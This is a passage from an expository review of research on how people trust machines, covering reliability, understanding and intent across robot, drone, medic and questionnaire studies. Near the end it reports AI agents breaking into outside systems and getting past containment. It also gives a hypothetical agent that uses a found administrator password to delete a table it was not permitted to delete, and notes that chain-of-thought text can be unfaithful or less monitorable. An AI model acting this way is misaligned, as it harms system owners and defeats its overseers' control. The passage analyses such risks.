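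This second account also reveals weaknesses in the design. The experimenters did not recruit all the groups at the same time. They added the two successful explanations in a later round, after seeing that the two-sensor version had little effect. They also excluded incomplete records, all of which came from people who received explanations. If less attentive people dropped out of those groups, the groups' results would look better than they should. Dropout alone probably does not explain a difference of 20 percentage points in correct choices, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

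### How people's own choices colour their ratings

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed the ratings from this experiment and a later one. The robot's readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version received the same advice and differed only in what they did with it. Gurney and colleagues controlled for the robot's version and how often each person followed its advice, and found that people who had chosen correctly more often still rated the robot as more benevolent. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.10 points higher in the second.

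Gurney and colleagues argue that people's own success or failure affects their view of the robot. If so, some of the extra trust that followed explanations may have come from surviving the missions rather than from understanding. The data cannot confirm this, because people who already thought well of the robot may have read its messages more carefully and chosen better as a result. The evidence is weakest for ratings of ability, which Wang and colleagues reported. Only 78 people in the first experiment completed that part of the questionnaire, and their ratings showed no clear effect of correct choices.

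The later experiment used a robot that learned from its mistakes during a single mission of 45 buildings. One version gave no reasons, a second gave the sensor readings behind its verdict, and a third gave the readings and also reported what it had learned. After an error, the third version might report that it had updated its model but would give the same recommendation if it got the same readings again. People who were told what the robot had learned followed its advice more often, and chose correctly more often, than either other group. The reports helped with the first of the two abilities in understanding, since people could learn from them how the robot would behave next time.

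### From explanation to better decisions

The usual case for explaining machines to their users runs in steps. Explanation improves understanding, understanding improves calibration, and so explanation improves decisions.

It is difficult to judge from people's own reports whether explanation improves understanding. Those who received only a confidence figure from the faulty robot rated their understanding at 5.51, though the figure contained no information about how the robot worked and they could not have learned from it that the camera was broken. With the perfect robot, people who received no explanation rated their understanding at 5.82. They seem to have felt that they understood the robot because it was always right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what people knew.

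Other experimenters have asked factual questions instead. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used Chen's model, describes an experiment with a small robot that carries supplies for a squad. Participants answered questions about the robot while using displays with different levels of transparency. They explained its actions and predicted its future state better when the display included all three levels than when it included only the first two. The display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their scores, and adding information about uncertainty did not improve them further. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload, when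 people supervised automated collision avoidance. The evidence supports this first step, though the gains can be small.

It is less certain that understanding a machine leads people to calibrate their trust in it. The 2018 review describes a supporting experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which a planning program recommended routes and vehicles to students managing a team of unmanned vehicles. The students were best at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones when the display showed all three levels. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues also found the best performance with the fullest display, but the students took longer to respond, and an air-defence operator might not have that extra time.

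The same review also describes contrary evidence from RoboLeader, a program that suggested route changes to people guiding a convoy. Some participants received only the suggestion, some also received a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and others received the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. People who also received the age of the information did not show that benefit. They reported more trust than those who received the reason alone, but they were more complacent and chose worse routes. The review suggests that they did not know how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. In a second experiment, which gave participants information about both routes, the reasons mostly did not help and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

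An explanation can also increase trust by excusing errors. Wang and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people learned, before using an automated aid, why it might make mistakes. They then trusted the aid more, even though it was unreliable and the explanation did not help them identify its wrong answers.

An explanation helps a person judge advice only if it tends to differ between right and wrong advice. Suppose five in six recommendations are right, and a reassuring message accompanies 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation with the message is right 94% of the time, and one without it only 26% of the time. If the message accompanies right and wrong advice equally often, a recommendation is right 83% of the time with or without it, and anyone who trusts the advice more because of the message is overtrusting it. The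 results with the scouting robot fit this condition. The confidence figure dropped when the sensors disagreed, which was often when the robot was wrong, while the faulty camera's reading stayed the same.

Information about the world can also help people make better decisions, even without an explanation of the machine. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to decide whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. All participants made a first decision after seeing six charts of the planned descent, and a final decision after seeing whether an AI system recommended going ahead. Before seeing the charts, some had also looked at the conditions around Mars: the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the required angle of entry. The system was always right for 90 participants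 and right 60% of the time for another 90, with its errors tied to particular weather conditions.

When the system was wrong, people who had seen the surrounding conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it, although they still did so in roughly 40% of cases. This result needs some caution, because Srivastava and colleagues found a significant effect only when they looked at the wrong recommendations separately, not across all the unreliable system's recommendations. People's ratings of trust in the system's capabilities did not change significantly, but they reported more effort and mental demand.

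In the experiment, people learned to reject bad advice without any detectable change in how much they said they trusted its source. A soldier could benefit in the same way by studying the street and forming his own estimate before looking at the drone's.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is evidence about how the model reached its answer, but not necessarily a full explanation. The scouting robot's confidence figure came directly from the calculation behind its advice, whereas a language model generates its chain of thought in the same way as any other text and may reach its answer by a route that the text leaves out. One test is to change a detail in the question. If the answer changes but the chain of thought never mentions that detail, the text has left out something that affected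 the answer. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it gave observers less help in working out what the model was doing.

Stated reasons can still be useful if they contain claims that a person can check. The software agent that asks to delete a database table may say that no code refers to the table. The developer cannot tell from this how the agent reached its conclusion, or whether it searched the code at all. But the developer can search the code for the table's name, and a single match would be enough to refuse the request.

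## Trust in the machine's intent

Suppose the developer searches the code and finds no reference to the table, as the agent claimed. Deleting the table could still be a mistake, because it may hold customer records that the company must keep by law, and an agent assigned to tidy a database may give that duty no weight. The agent would then have the facts right and a true reason for its request, but its objective would differ from what the developer wants, which is a problem of intent.

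### Four meanings of intent

People use "intent" for at least four things, and any one of them can go wrong while the others are in order.

| Meaning | Question it raises | How it could fail in the building search |
|---|---|---|
| The makers' purpose | Why did someone build this machine and put it to this use? | The manufacturer wants to sell more armoured robots, so its software recommends them too often. |
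| The objective | What does the machine's program or training lead it to bring about? | The designers wanted fewer injuries, but the program minimises only the injuries that soldiers report. |
| The weights | How much of one good will it give up for another? | The program counts both health and time, but values health less than the soldier does. |
| The authorised scope | Does it keep to the actions that someone has allowed? | A drone with orders to scan one building also enters the house next door. |

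The remedies differ too. A soldier who suspects the manufacturer can ask for an independent test, and someone could correct the weights with a slider. Fixing a wrong objective usually requires redesigning the software. Scope depends partly on what the machine can physically or technically do, so its owners can limit it from outside.

The 2019 questionnaire covers the first meaning, the developers' intention. Most experiments on intent have varied the third meaning, because experimenters can set weights precisely without changing anything else.

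### Whether machines have intentions

The objection that machines have no motives applies even more directly to intent than to trust. On this view, nothing in a machine should be called intent, so advice that gets a soldier shot is a sign of poor performance rather than bad intent.

People need to predict what a machine will do in cases they have not seen, and knowing its objective is often the quickest way to do so. Someone who knows that a route planner minimises travel time can predict, without reading its code, that it will send a convoy through a dangerous district if that route is fastest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Performance also has to be measured against some goal, so calling bad advice "poor performance" doesn't specify whose goal is being used.

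People's views about machine minds affect whether they delegate decisions to machines, though not always in the same direction. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two earlier findings. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, partly because machines lack agency and emotional experience. Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, because the AI seemed to have weaker intentions and so to be less likely to act in its own interest. A simulation should therefore not assume that seeing a machine as mindless always lowers trust.

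Atkinson (2015), in *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, describes a three-year project for the US Air Force on a richer idea of intent. He treated benevolence as a structure of connected beliefs and concluded that it depends on whether people see the machine as an agent and as alive in some sense. He matched part of this structure to internal states of autonomous systems, but those states proved too difficult to measure.

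Atkinson found evidence that people judge machines by some of the qualities they look for in other people. He lists competence, predictability, openness and safety, but not benevolence. When he asked people which qualities mattered to them without describing a specific situation, their answers poorly predicted their actual delegation decisions. He also designed an experiment with a rescue robot in a simulated dangerous environment, where benevolence might matter more, but the project ended before the trials were complete. The evidence that people need to see a machine as kind before they will trust it is therefore weak, and there is more evidence that they care about its priorities.

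### Perfect estimates with the wrong weights

In the building search, the machine can be perfectly reliable while its intent differs from the soldier's. Suppose its threat estimates are exactly right, so that 50 of every 100 buildings it rates at 50% contain a gunman. The soldier values a point of health at 10 seconds, so his cut-off for using the armoured robot is still 0.30. The machine's program counts a point as only 4 seconds, so the 5 points he would lose to a gunman count as 20 seconds instead of 50. Using the robot takes 15 seconds, so the program's cut-off is 15/20 = 0.75.

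When a building has a threat probability of 0.5, the soldier wants protection but the machine advises against it. The total costs over 100 such buildings explain this disagreement.

| Whose weights | Robot at all 100 buildings | Robot at none |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier's (10 seconds a point) | 1,500 seconds | 2,500 seconds |
| The machine's (4 seconds a point) | 1,500 seconds | 1,000 seconds |

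If the soldier follows the advice, he ends up 1,000 seconds worse off, measured by his own weights, even though the machine has made no error at any building.

The soldier and the machine disagree when the threat probability is between 0.30 and 0.75, a range that includes the Michigan base rate of 0.575. Below 0.30 both would choose to go in unprotected, and above 0.75 both would choose to use the robot. How often they disagree depends on how uncertain the scans are. If the drone could always tell whether a gunman was inside, every probability would be 0 or 1, and they would agree at every building. The soldier might work with the machine for months without discovering that its priorities differed from his. If dust then degraded the scans, more of the estimates would fall in the middle range, and the advice would begin to conflict with his priorities even though the estimates were still correct.

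The outcomes don't help the person much in finding the cause. Half of the buildings rated at a 50% threat level have no gunman, so the advice looks good. At the other half, a gunman shoots him, and the sensor seems to have failed. If he then stops believing the sensor's threat levels, he loses accurate information. He should keep using the threat level and ignore the recommendation, which he can do only if the display shows both.

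With both, he can also work out the machine's weights. If the machine advises against using the robot at a threat level of 0.70 and in favour at 0.80, its cut-off is between the two, so it must value a point of health at between about 3.8 and 4.3 seconds.

### How people judge a machine's priorities

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people notice a machine's priorities and act on them. Each of 400 people recruited online played a game with a simulated drone that searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants said which location they would choose, predicted the drone's choice, and then either let it decide or gave up some points to control it themselves.

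The drone came in four versions, which combined high or low capability with a risk-taking or cautious strategy. The high-capability versions always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The low-capability versions succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The risk-taking versions pursued more targets, even where failure was likely, while the cautious ones tended to choose safer locations.

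After five rounds of searching, participants decided whether to delegate two new tasks, without seeing the results. Mapping required the same skill in bad weather as searching, but the choice was between wide coverage and accuracy. Firefighting required a new skill, but involved the same choice as searching, between risk and caution.

People who believed they were working with a robot could tell the versions apart to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated capability at 0.52 for the capable drones and 0.29 for the others, and willingness to take risks at 0.66 for the risk-taking drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones. Capability ratings changed less when people moved to mapping (0.14) than when they moved to firefighting (0.17), while risk-taking ratings changed less when they moved to firefighting (0.16) than to mapping (0.22). These differences are small, but they suggest that people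 carry over beliefs about skill and priorities separately, although no separate factor for intent appeared in some analyses of questionnaires.

Whether a drone's priorities matched the person's had a large effect on delegation. Xie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the decisions. Its coefficients imply that the 0.24 gap between the ratings of risk-taking and cautious drones would cut a cautious person's odds of delegating by about a third, and raise the odds by about two-thirds for someone who preferred the riskier option. The gap in rated capability would raise anyone's odds by about a quarter. Leaving out intention worsened the model's fit much more than leaving out capability, and a model with only overall trust fit about as poorly as the one without intention.

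Participants gave their ratings after each decision, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the drone to fit what they had just done. That would exaggerate the link between beliefs and choices. The only stakes were points and a possible ten-dollar bonus.

The experiment also shows that a machine's priorities can hide poor ability. A cautious drone goes where it is likely to succeed, so it fails less often. Half of the participants thought another person was controlling the drone, although the same software made the choices. In that group, 62.5% of those with the less capable, cautious drone described it as highly capable, and only 25% identified it correctly. A machine that nearly always recommends the armoured robot could likewise gain a good reputation despite a poor sensor, because hardly anyone who follows its advice gets shot.

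People who thought their partner was human also reported more trust and more similar priorities, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

### Machines that learn a person's priorities

If a mismatch in weights lowers trust, a machine could try to learn the user's weights and adopt them. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, report two experiments that tried this in the Michigan task. They compared three strategies:

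- The non-learner keeps fixed weights and assumes that the participant shares them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the participant's weights and uses them to predict what the participant will do, but bases its advice on its own.
- The adaptive learner estimates the participant's weights and bases its advice on them.

The learning strategies began with a probability for each possible weight on health and revised these probabilities after every choice. For example, if a participant called up the robot against advice, the software shifted probability towards weights that favour health. Every participant completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each strategy, in an order that varied between people.

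The software started with different estimates in the two experiments. In the first, with 30 students, the estimate came from earlier participants, most of whom had cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 students, the software treated all weights as equally likely. Performance in the table is a score out of 100 that combines the health and time left at the end according to each participant's stated priorities.

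| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good starting estimate: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
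| No starting estimate: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a good starting estimate, people trusted the adaptive learner much more and followed its advice at about seven more sites. They also reported less frustration and thought they were doing better. But the differences in performance were not statistically significant in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants already had enough information on the display to decide for themselves. They could ignore advice that did not suit them without losing much. A soldier who could not see the threat level, or had no time to think about it, would presumably lose more from a mismatch.

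Adapting did not help when the starting estimate was good, because the software's weights were already close to what most participants wanted. The only significant difference was that people reported less intention to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that its changing advice may have made it less predictable. If so, adapting made the machine harder to understand without improving trust in its intent.

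Even the non-learner received average trust of 0.73 in the first experiment, but only 0.42 in the second. The groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trust depended on the machine having suitable weights, whether or not it had learned them from the user.

It is less clear that participants trusted the adaptive learner because they thought it shared their priorities. Its recommendations matched what they already intended to do more often than the other strategies' did, and people may just trust an adviser who agrees with them. The experimenters did not ask what participants thought the machine was trying to achieve.

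The evidence also comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 12 engineering students, who may be among the 24 in the second experiment. The 2024 chapter that describes the simulation reports the second experiment again.

In that simulation, a mismatch in weights lowered trust when threats were common but had little effect when they were rare. The result depends on how the simulated person updates trust, which rises if the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative and falls otherwise. A machine with equal weights never recommends protection here, so for a person who cares more about health, its advice turns out well only at sites without threats. It therefore succeeds at 70% of sites if 30% have threats, but at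 only 30% of sites if 70% have them.

The same rule can lower trust in a machine that has the right weights. When the simulated person and the machine were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The machine recommended protection against small risks, as the person would have wanted, but there was usually no threat, so the time spent on protection looked wasted.

Intent does not necessarily matter more as the threat rises. If the soldier's cut-off is 0.30 and the machine's is 0.75, they disagree at buildings where the threat is between those values but agree again above 0.75. The experiments can't show how the importance of intent changes with the threat, because all the missions had about the same high share of threats.

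### Medics and machines with similar priorities

Military medics face choices in which experts disagree about what matters most. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study these choices. Its stated aim was to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in situations that often have no single right answer (DARPA, 2022). DARPA chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and a different company, CACI, to carry out the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

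The researchers first measure a medic's priorities with a series of hard choices about whom to treat. For example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may treat several moderately injured people before one who is close to death. The researchers then show the medic decisions made by algorithms with similar or different priorities, and ask how much the medic trusts each algorithm and how much they would delegate to it.

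In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) found that similarity did not significantly predict trust in a trial run with 32 military and civilian medical staff. They simplified the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each injury, and tried again. This time, similarity predicted trust and delegation when the priority was the number of lives saved, but not when it was patients' later quality of life. After they changed how they scored people's priorities and reanalysed the same data, similarity predicted trust and delegation for both priorities. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because they devised the new scoring after seeing where the old scoring failed.

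*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by the evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues), covers other priorities, including whether to favour patients from one's own unit and whether to favour those who were not to blame for the situation. Among 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, similarity predicted trust. The correlations were 0.22 for single priorities and 0.23 for combinations, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

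When participants had to choose between an algorithm matched to them and a standard one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. This figure is much more striking than the small correlations but compatible with them, since even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. It doesn't measure how many people would hand over the decision if they could keep it.

Smith and colleagues ran a pilot for the programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when an algorithm made the same choice as the participant. Compared with an explanation available at the press of a button, having none lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36% when the algorithm disagreed with the participant and by about 10% when it agreed. In these estimates, explanations helped more when the algorithm disagreed, although Smith and colleagues conclude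 that they helped most when people already agreed with it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the pilot does not show that explanation and agreement reinforce each other.

In October 2025, British researchers used the programme's methods with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes the design but gives no results. The researchers measured each medic's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions by an AI playing a lead medic, whose priorities were similar to or different from their own. They said whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

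Cohn and colleagues also did not tell participants whether the decision-makers were human. This keeps general attitudes to AI out of the comparison, but participants may have taken the decision-makers for people. The effect could be smaller when medics know they are dealing with a machine, particularly if they share the aversion that Bigman and Gray found.

According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the programme's second phase began in April 2025 and aims at delegation without a human in the loop. It also extends the work to cybersecurity, where defenders have to balance keeping data secret, accurate and available, as Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains.

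Delegating decisions to a machine makes it more important to ask whose priorities it should share. An algorithm matched to a medic who favours his own unit will prioritise his comrades for treatment, and he will probably trust it more for doing so. His trust may be well founded, since the machine does what he wants. But a wounded soldier from another unit has good reason to object, and the medic's commander might too.

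### Agents that exceed their authority

The hardest cases concern whether a machine stays within its authorised scope. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

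Greater ability makes this failure worse, because a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle. The failure can occur even when the agent has the objective and weights the user wanted. Suppose the developer's agent lacks permission to delete a table, finds an administrator's password in an old file, and uses it to delete the table anyway. The agent has done its task well, and a developer who sees only the tidy database may trust it more after the breach than before.

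The developer also cannot work out an agent's respect for limits from a few recommendations, the way the soldier could work out the machine's cut-off, because breaches may be rare and still matter a great deal. Suppose the agent saves the developer ten minutes on each request, and a breach would take 200 hours to repair. Delegating without checks is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is below 1 in 1,200 per request. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 requests without a breach, or 90 afternoons at the developer's current pace. Even then, the record would be evidence only about similar requests.

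The developer can more easily give the agent an account that can read the database but not delete anything. The agent can then propose deletions, but someone else has to carry them out. The developer then relies less on trust in the agent's intent, but only as far as the barrier holds. Some of the agents in 2026 got past barriers their developers had built to contain them.

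## Whether the three components can be measured apart

A better sensor improves reliability, a clearer display improves understanding, and corrected weights or a restricted account deal with problems of intent. Anyone who wants to choose among these remedies by asking people why they distrust a machine has to be able to tell their beliefs apart. The case for splitting trust into components therefore rests on three premises:

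1. People hold distinct beliefs about a machine's reliability, its workings and its intent.
2. Questionnaires or other instruments can separate those beliefs.
3. Each belief responds to a different remedy.

People can hold distinct beliefs about a machine when a task gives them a reason to. In Xie's drone game, players revised their ratings of a drone's skill and its risk tolerance by different amounts when its job changed. A soldier who accepts the threat level the drone reports but ignores its recommendation also holds two opinions of it, which a single trust score cannot represent.

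But people often let an overall impression influence every specific judgement, which psychologists call the halo effect. Participants in the scouting-robot experiments gave the perfect robot high marks for understanding even when it had explained nothing. Those who had made more correct choices also thought the robot was more benevolent. So people may be able to tell the components apart but not do so when they fill in a questionnaire.

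### Körber's factor analysis

Körber, who created the TiA questionnaire, tested it in two rounds. The first, with 94 people, cut 57 candidate questions to 17. In the second, 58 people watched videos of automated driving and answered the remaining questions. Körber then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together from one person to the next. Researchers call each group a factor and infer that its answers reflect a common belief or feeling.

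The questionnaire's design implied five factors, one for each scale except trust itself, but the questions about developers' intention did not form a separate factor. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, note that these questions merged with most of those about understanding.

The two main factors correlated strongly, at 0.65, so people who thought the system reliable also tended to think they understood it. But if ratings follow a bell curve, about 27% of people are still above average on one belief and below average on the other.

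The lack of a separate factor for intent is weaker evidence against intent as a distinct component than it appears. Only two questions covered intent, one on whether the developers are trustworthy and one on whether they take the user's well-being seriously. A video of a car in traffic shows how the car drives but almost nothing about its developers, so viewers probably judged the developers by the driving. Factor analysis can find a separate belief only if something in the study makes that belief vary separately, and nothing in this study did. Neither question covered the machine's weights or its authorised scope.

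Körber also compared ratings of a working system with ratings of a faulty one and reported the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Measure | Difference between the working and faulty systems (*d*) | Chance that a random viewer of the working system gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability scale | 1.05 | 77% |
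| One direct question about trust | 0.71 | 69% |
| Total score | 0.33 (not significant) | 59% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes bell-shaped scores.

Supporters of decomposition can point out that a researcher who looked only at the total score would have concluded that viewers barely noticed the fault, although their answers about reliability showed that they had. Much of this discrepancy comes from adding the scales together. If three scales correlate at 0.65 with one another, and a fault moves one of them by 1.05 standard deviations and the others not at all, the total moves by only 1.05 / √(3 + 6 × 0.65), or about 0.40 standard deviations.

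Sceptics can point out that the direct question provided most of the information the reliability scale did, with much less effort. The comparison also tested only one of the components. To show that reliability and understanding are separable, an experimenter would need one change that affects only the reliability ratings and another that affects only the understanding ratings.

The sample was small for any of these purposes. If 29 people saw each version, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 for the reliability scale and from about −0.2 to 0.85 for the total score. The questionnaire meets 8 of 13 criteria in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, an expert review of it for researchers in human-robot interaction. The shortcomings include too few people for the number of initial questions and no second test of the factor structure. Körber also added the two questions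 about trust itself after the analysis, bringing the total to 19, so the study could not test whether trust is separate from the beliefs that underlie it.

### What other questionnaires find

Razin and Feigh collected 62 questionnaires from 173 experiments on trust in machines. A third of the experiments used a survey that the experimenters had written themselves. Among the questionnaires that divide trust into several factors, 25 had factors that met the review's standards for reliability and validity. Razin and Feigh matched those factors to a common list, and four entries on that list correspond roughly to the three components.

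| Component | Razin and Feigh's name | Questionnaires with this factor (of 25) | Link with general trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Capability-based trust | 19 | 0.47 |
| Understanding | Shared mental model | 12 | 0.47 |
| Intent: supports the user's goals | Affective trust | 15 | 0.37 |
| Intent: keeps to rules and norms | Structural trust | 9 | 0.40 |

The last column gives partial correlations, which measure the link that remains after controlling for the other factors in each study. Beliefs about goals and rules predict general trust almost as well as beliefs about capability. The difference is larger for people's intention to use the machine, with partial correlations of 0.28 for capability and 0.12 for structural trust. Measuring the components separately therefore adds information, because two people with equal general trust could differ in how readily they would use the machine.

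The review probably makes the components look more distinct than they are, because it selected questionnaires whose factors had already passed tests. Its estimates also rest on few sources. Of the 29 relationships Razin and Feigh examined, 15 have a single source. Nine have three or more, and in seven of those the strength of the relationship varied greatly among studies.

Beliefs about the machine's capability and about its support for the user's goals correlated at 0.66 in the two studies that measured both, almost the same as the correlation between Körber's main factors. Razin and Feigh observe that when a survey includes too few questions about shared goals, those questions often merge with other factors. That would explain why no intent factor emerged from a scale with two questions on intent.

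The most common questionnaire in research on trust in AI does not use these components. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000, with 12 questions meant to yield one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked properly and the other failed. When the car failed, it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and when the chatbot failed, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single factor fitted the answers badly. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better, although one fit measure still missed the standard the researchers had set.

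The split between trust and distrust may come partly from how the questions are worded. All seven trust questions are positive and all five distrust questions are negative, and Razin and Feigh warn that people's answers often cluster by wording alone. Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust also relate to emotions with different strengths, which would not happen if they were simply opposites. Either way, the split does not help identify which component of trust is low. When the chatbot failed, average trust was 2.00 instead of 4.57 on the seven-point scale, and average distrust was 4.81 instead of 2.31. A soldier's high distrust score would not show whether he doubted the drone's camera or its priorities.

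Research on TrustSix, a newer scale, comes closest to establishing how much the components share. In *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct*, Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) asked 883 people about fictional systems for detecting skin cancer, identifying poisonous mushrooms and driving a car. Their analysis allowed each answer to depend on a general factor shared by all the questions and on a specific factor. They found a strong general factor and five specific ones: integrity, unbiasedness, perceived performance, vigilance and transparency.

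The general factor accounted for 75% to 80% of the variation in total scores, and all the factors together accounted for 97% to 98%, so the specific factors contributed about a fifth. Researchers can therefore measure how much people trust a system from the total score with little loss of information, but they need the specific factors to explain why people trust it. The participants in this study were judging systems they had only read about.

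Scales for conversational AI divide trust differently again. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024), 33 questions produced two factors, a cognitive one that explained 43% of the variation and an emotional one that explained 23%. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports four factors: emotional trust, competence, perceived risk, and benevolence combined with integrity. This last result is nearly the reverse of Körber's, since intent is separate from competence and understanding has no factor of its own. Perhaps chatbot users have more reason to judge the system's motives than viewers of a driving video do, because the chatbot talks to them and comes from a famous company.

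The number of factors depends on the machine, the questions and people's experience of the machine. The distinction between what a machine can do and whose interests it serves has the broadest support. People's understanding of the machine is harder to isolate by questionnaire, and factual questions probably measure it better.

### One question or many

The Michigan task measures trust with a single slider rating, and about an eighth of the experiments in Razin and Feigh's review also used just one question. A single question disrupts the task less than a full questionnaire. Answering all 19 TiA questions after each of 40 sites would mean 760 answers per mission, and the soldier would be concentrating on the questionnaire. Razin and Feigh recommend short scales during a task and longer ones before and after it. They recommend at least three questions even in a short scale, because answers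 to a single question fluctuate too much when people answer it repeatedly.

Fluctuation does more damage to diagnosis than to measurement of overall trust. To learn which component failed, a researcher has to compare two ratings, and the gap between them contains the noise of both. Let *s* be the share of the variation in each rating that reflects real differences between people, and *r* the correlation between the underlying beliefs. If the two ratings vary equally, the share of the variation in the gap that is real is

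*s* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *s* × *r*).

With Körber's correlation of 0.65, 76% of the variation in the gap between two good scales (*s* = 0.9) is real rather than measurement error, compared with only 45% for two single questions (*s* = 0.7). A slider for each component would be quick enough to use at every site, but the gap between two sliders at a single site would be weak evidence about an individual soldier. Averages over many sites or many soldiers would be more useful.

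### Different remedies for different failures

Ratings only partly support the idea that each belief responds to its own remedy. When the scouting robot reported its confidence, people's ratings of its ability and of their own understanding both rose, although its camera was still broken. In an earlier experiment, Razin and Feigh found that familiarity with a machine affected trust in its capability but not trust that it would keep to the rules. However, another study in their review found a link of 0.21 between familiarity and trust in rule-keeping.

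The remedies differ much more clearly in their effects on the machine. A more accurate sensor, for example, does not correct a program that gives too little weight to the soldier's health. It can therefore be worth separating the components even when people's ratings of them are nearly indistinguishable, because the machine's faults are distinct.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, Tate (2021) also argues that treating trust in AI as a single thing is not useful. But he divides it by whose trust is needed and what they need to believe. Buyers of a self-driving car want to know that it is safe and worth its price, regulators want to know that it obeys the law, and other road users want to know that it will not run them over. Each group needs different evidence. For example, when American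 Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

His argument is useful for its account of trustworthiness, though it is no evidence that one person holds three beliefs. On this account, a system is trustworthy if it dependably does its job well, avoids doing undesirable things, and gets used correctly by the people it works with. Testers can examine these conditions one at a time without asking anyone how much they trust the system. For the drone, they can count its misses, check whether it ever enters a building without orders, and watch whether soldiers misread its display.

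### How the components combine

Suppose a soldier's beliefs do separate, and on a scale from 0 to 1 he rates the drone at 0.9 for reliability, 0.8 for understanding and 0.2 for intent. His overall trust depends on the rule that combines them:

- The average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.63. Strength in one component makes up for weakness in another.
- The minimum is 0.2. Only the weakest component counts.
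- The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14. Every component counts, but a low one shrinks the effect of the rest.

He is fairly trusting under the average but hardly trusts the drone at all under the other two rules. Yet his overall rating could not show which rule he uses, because a low rating might mean only that he cares a great deal about intent. An average that gives intent 80% of the weight and the other two components 10% each comes to 0.33.

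The rules differ more clearly in how trust responds to a change. Suppose an experimenter holds understanding at 0.8 and raises perceived reliability from 0.5 to 0.9, once with a drone that shares the soldier's priorities and once with one that does not.

| Rule | Trust when intent is 0.8 | Trust when intent is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Rises from 0.70 to 0.83 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.63 |
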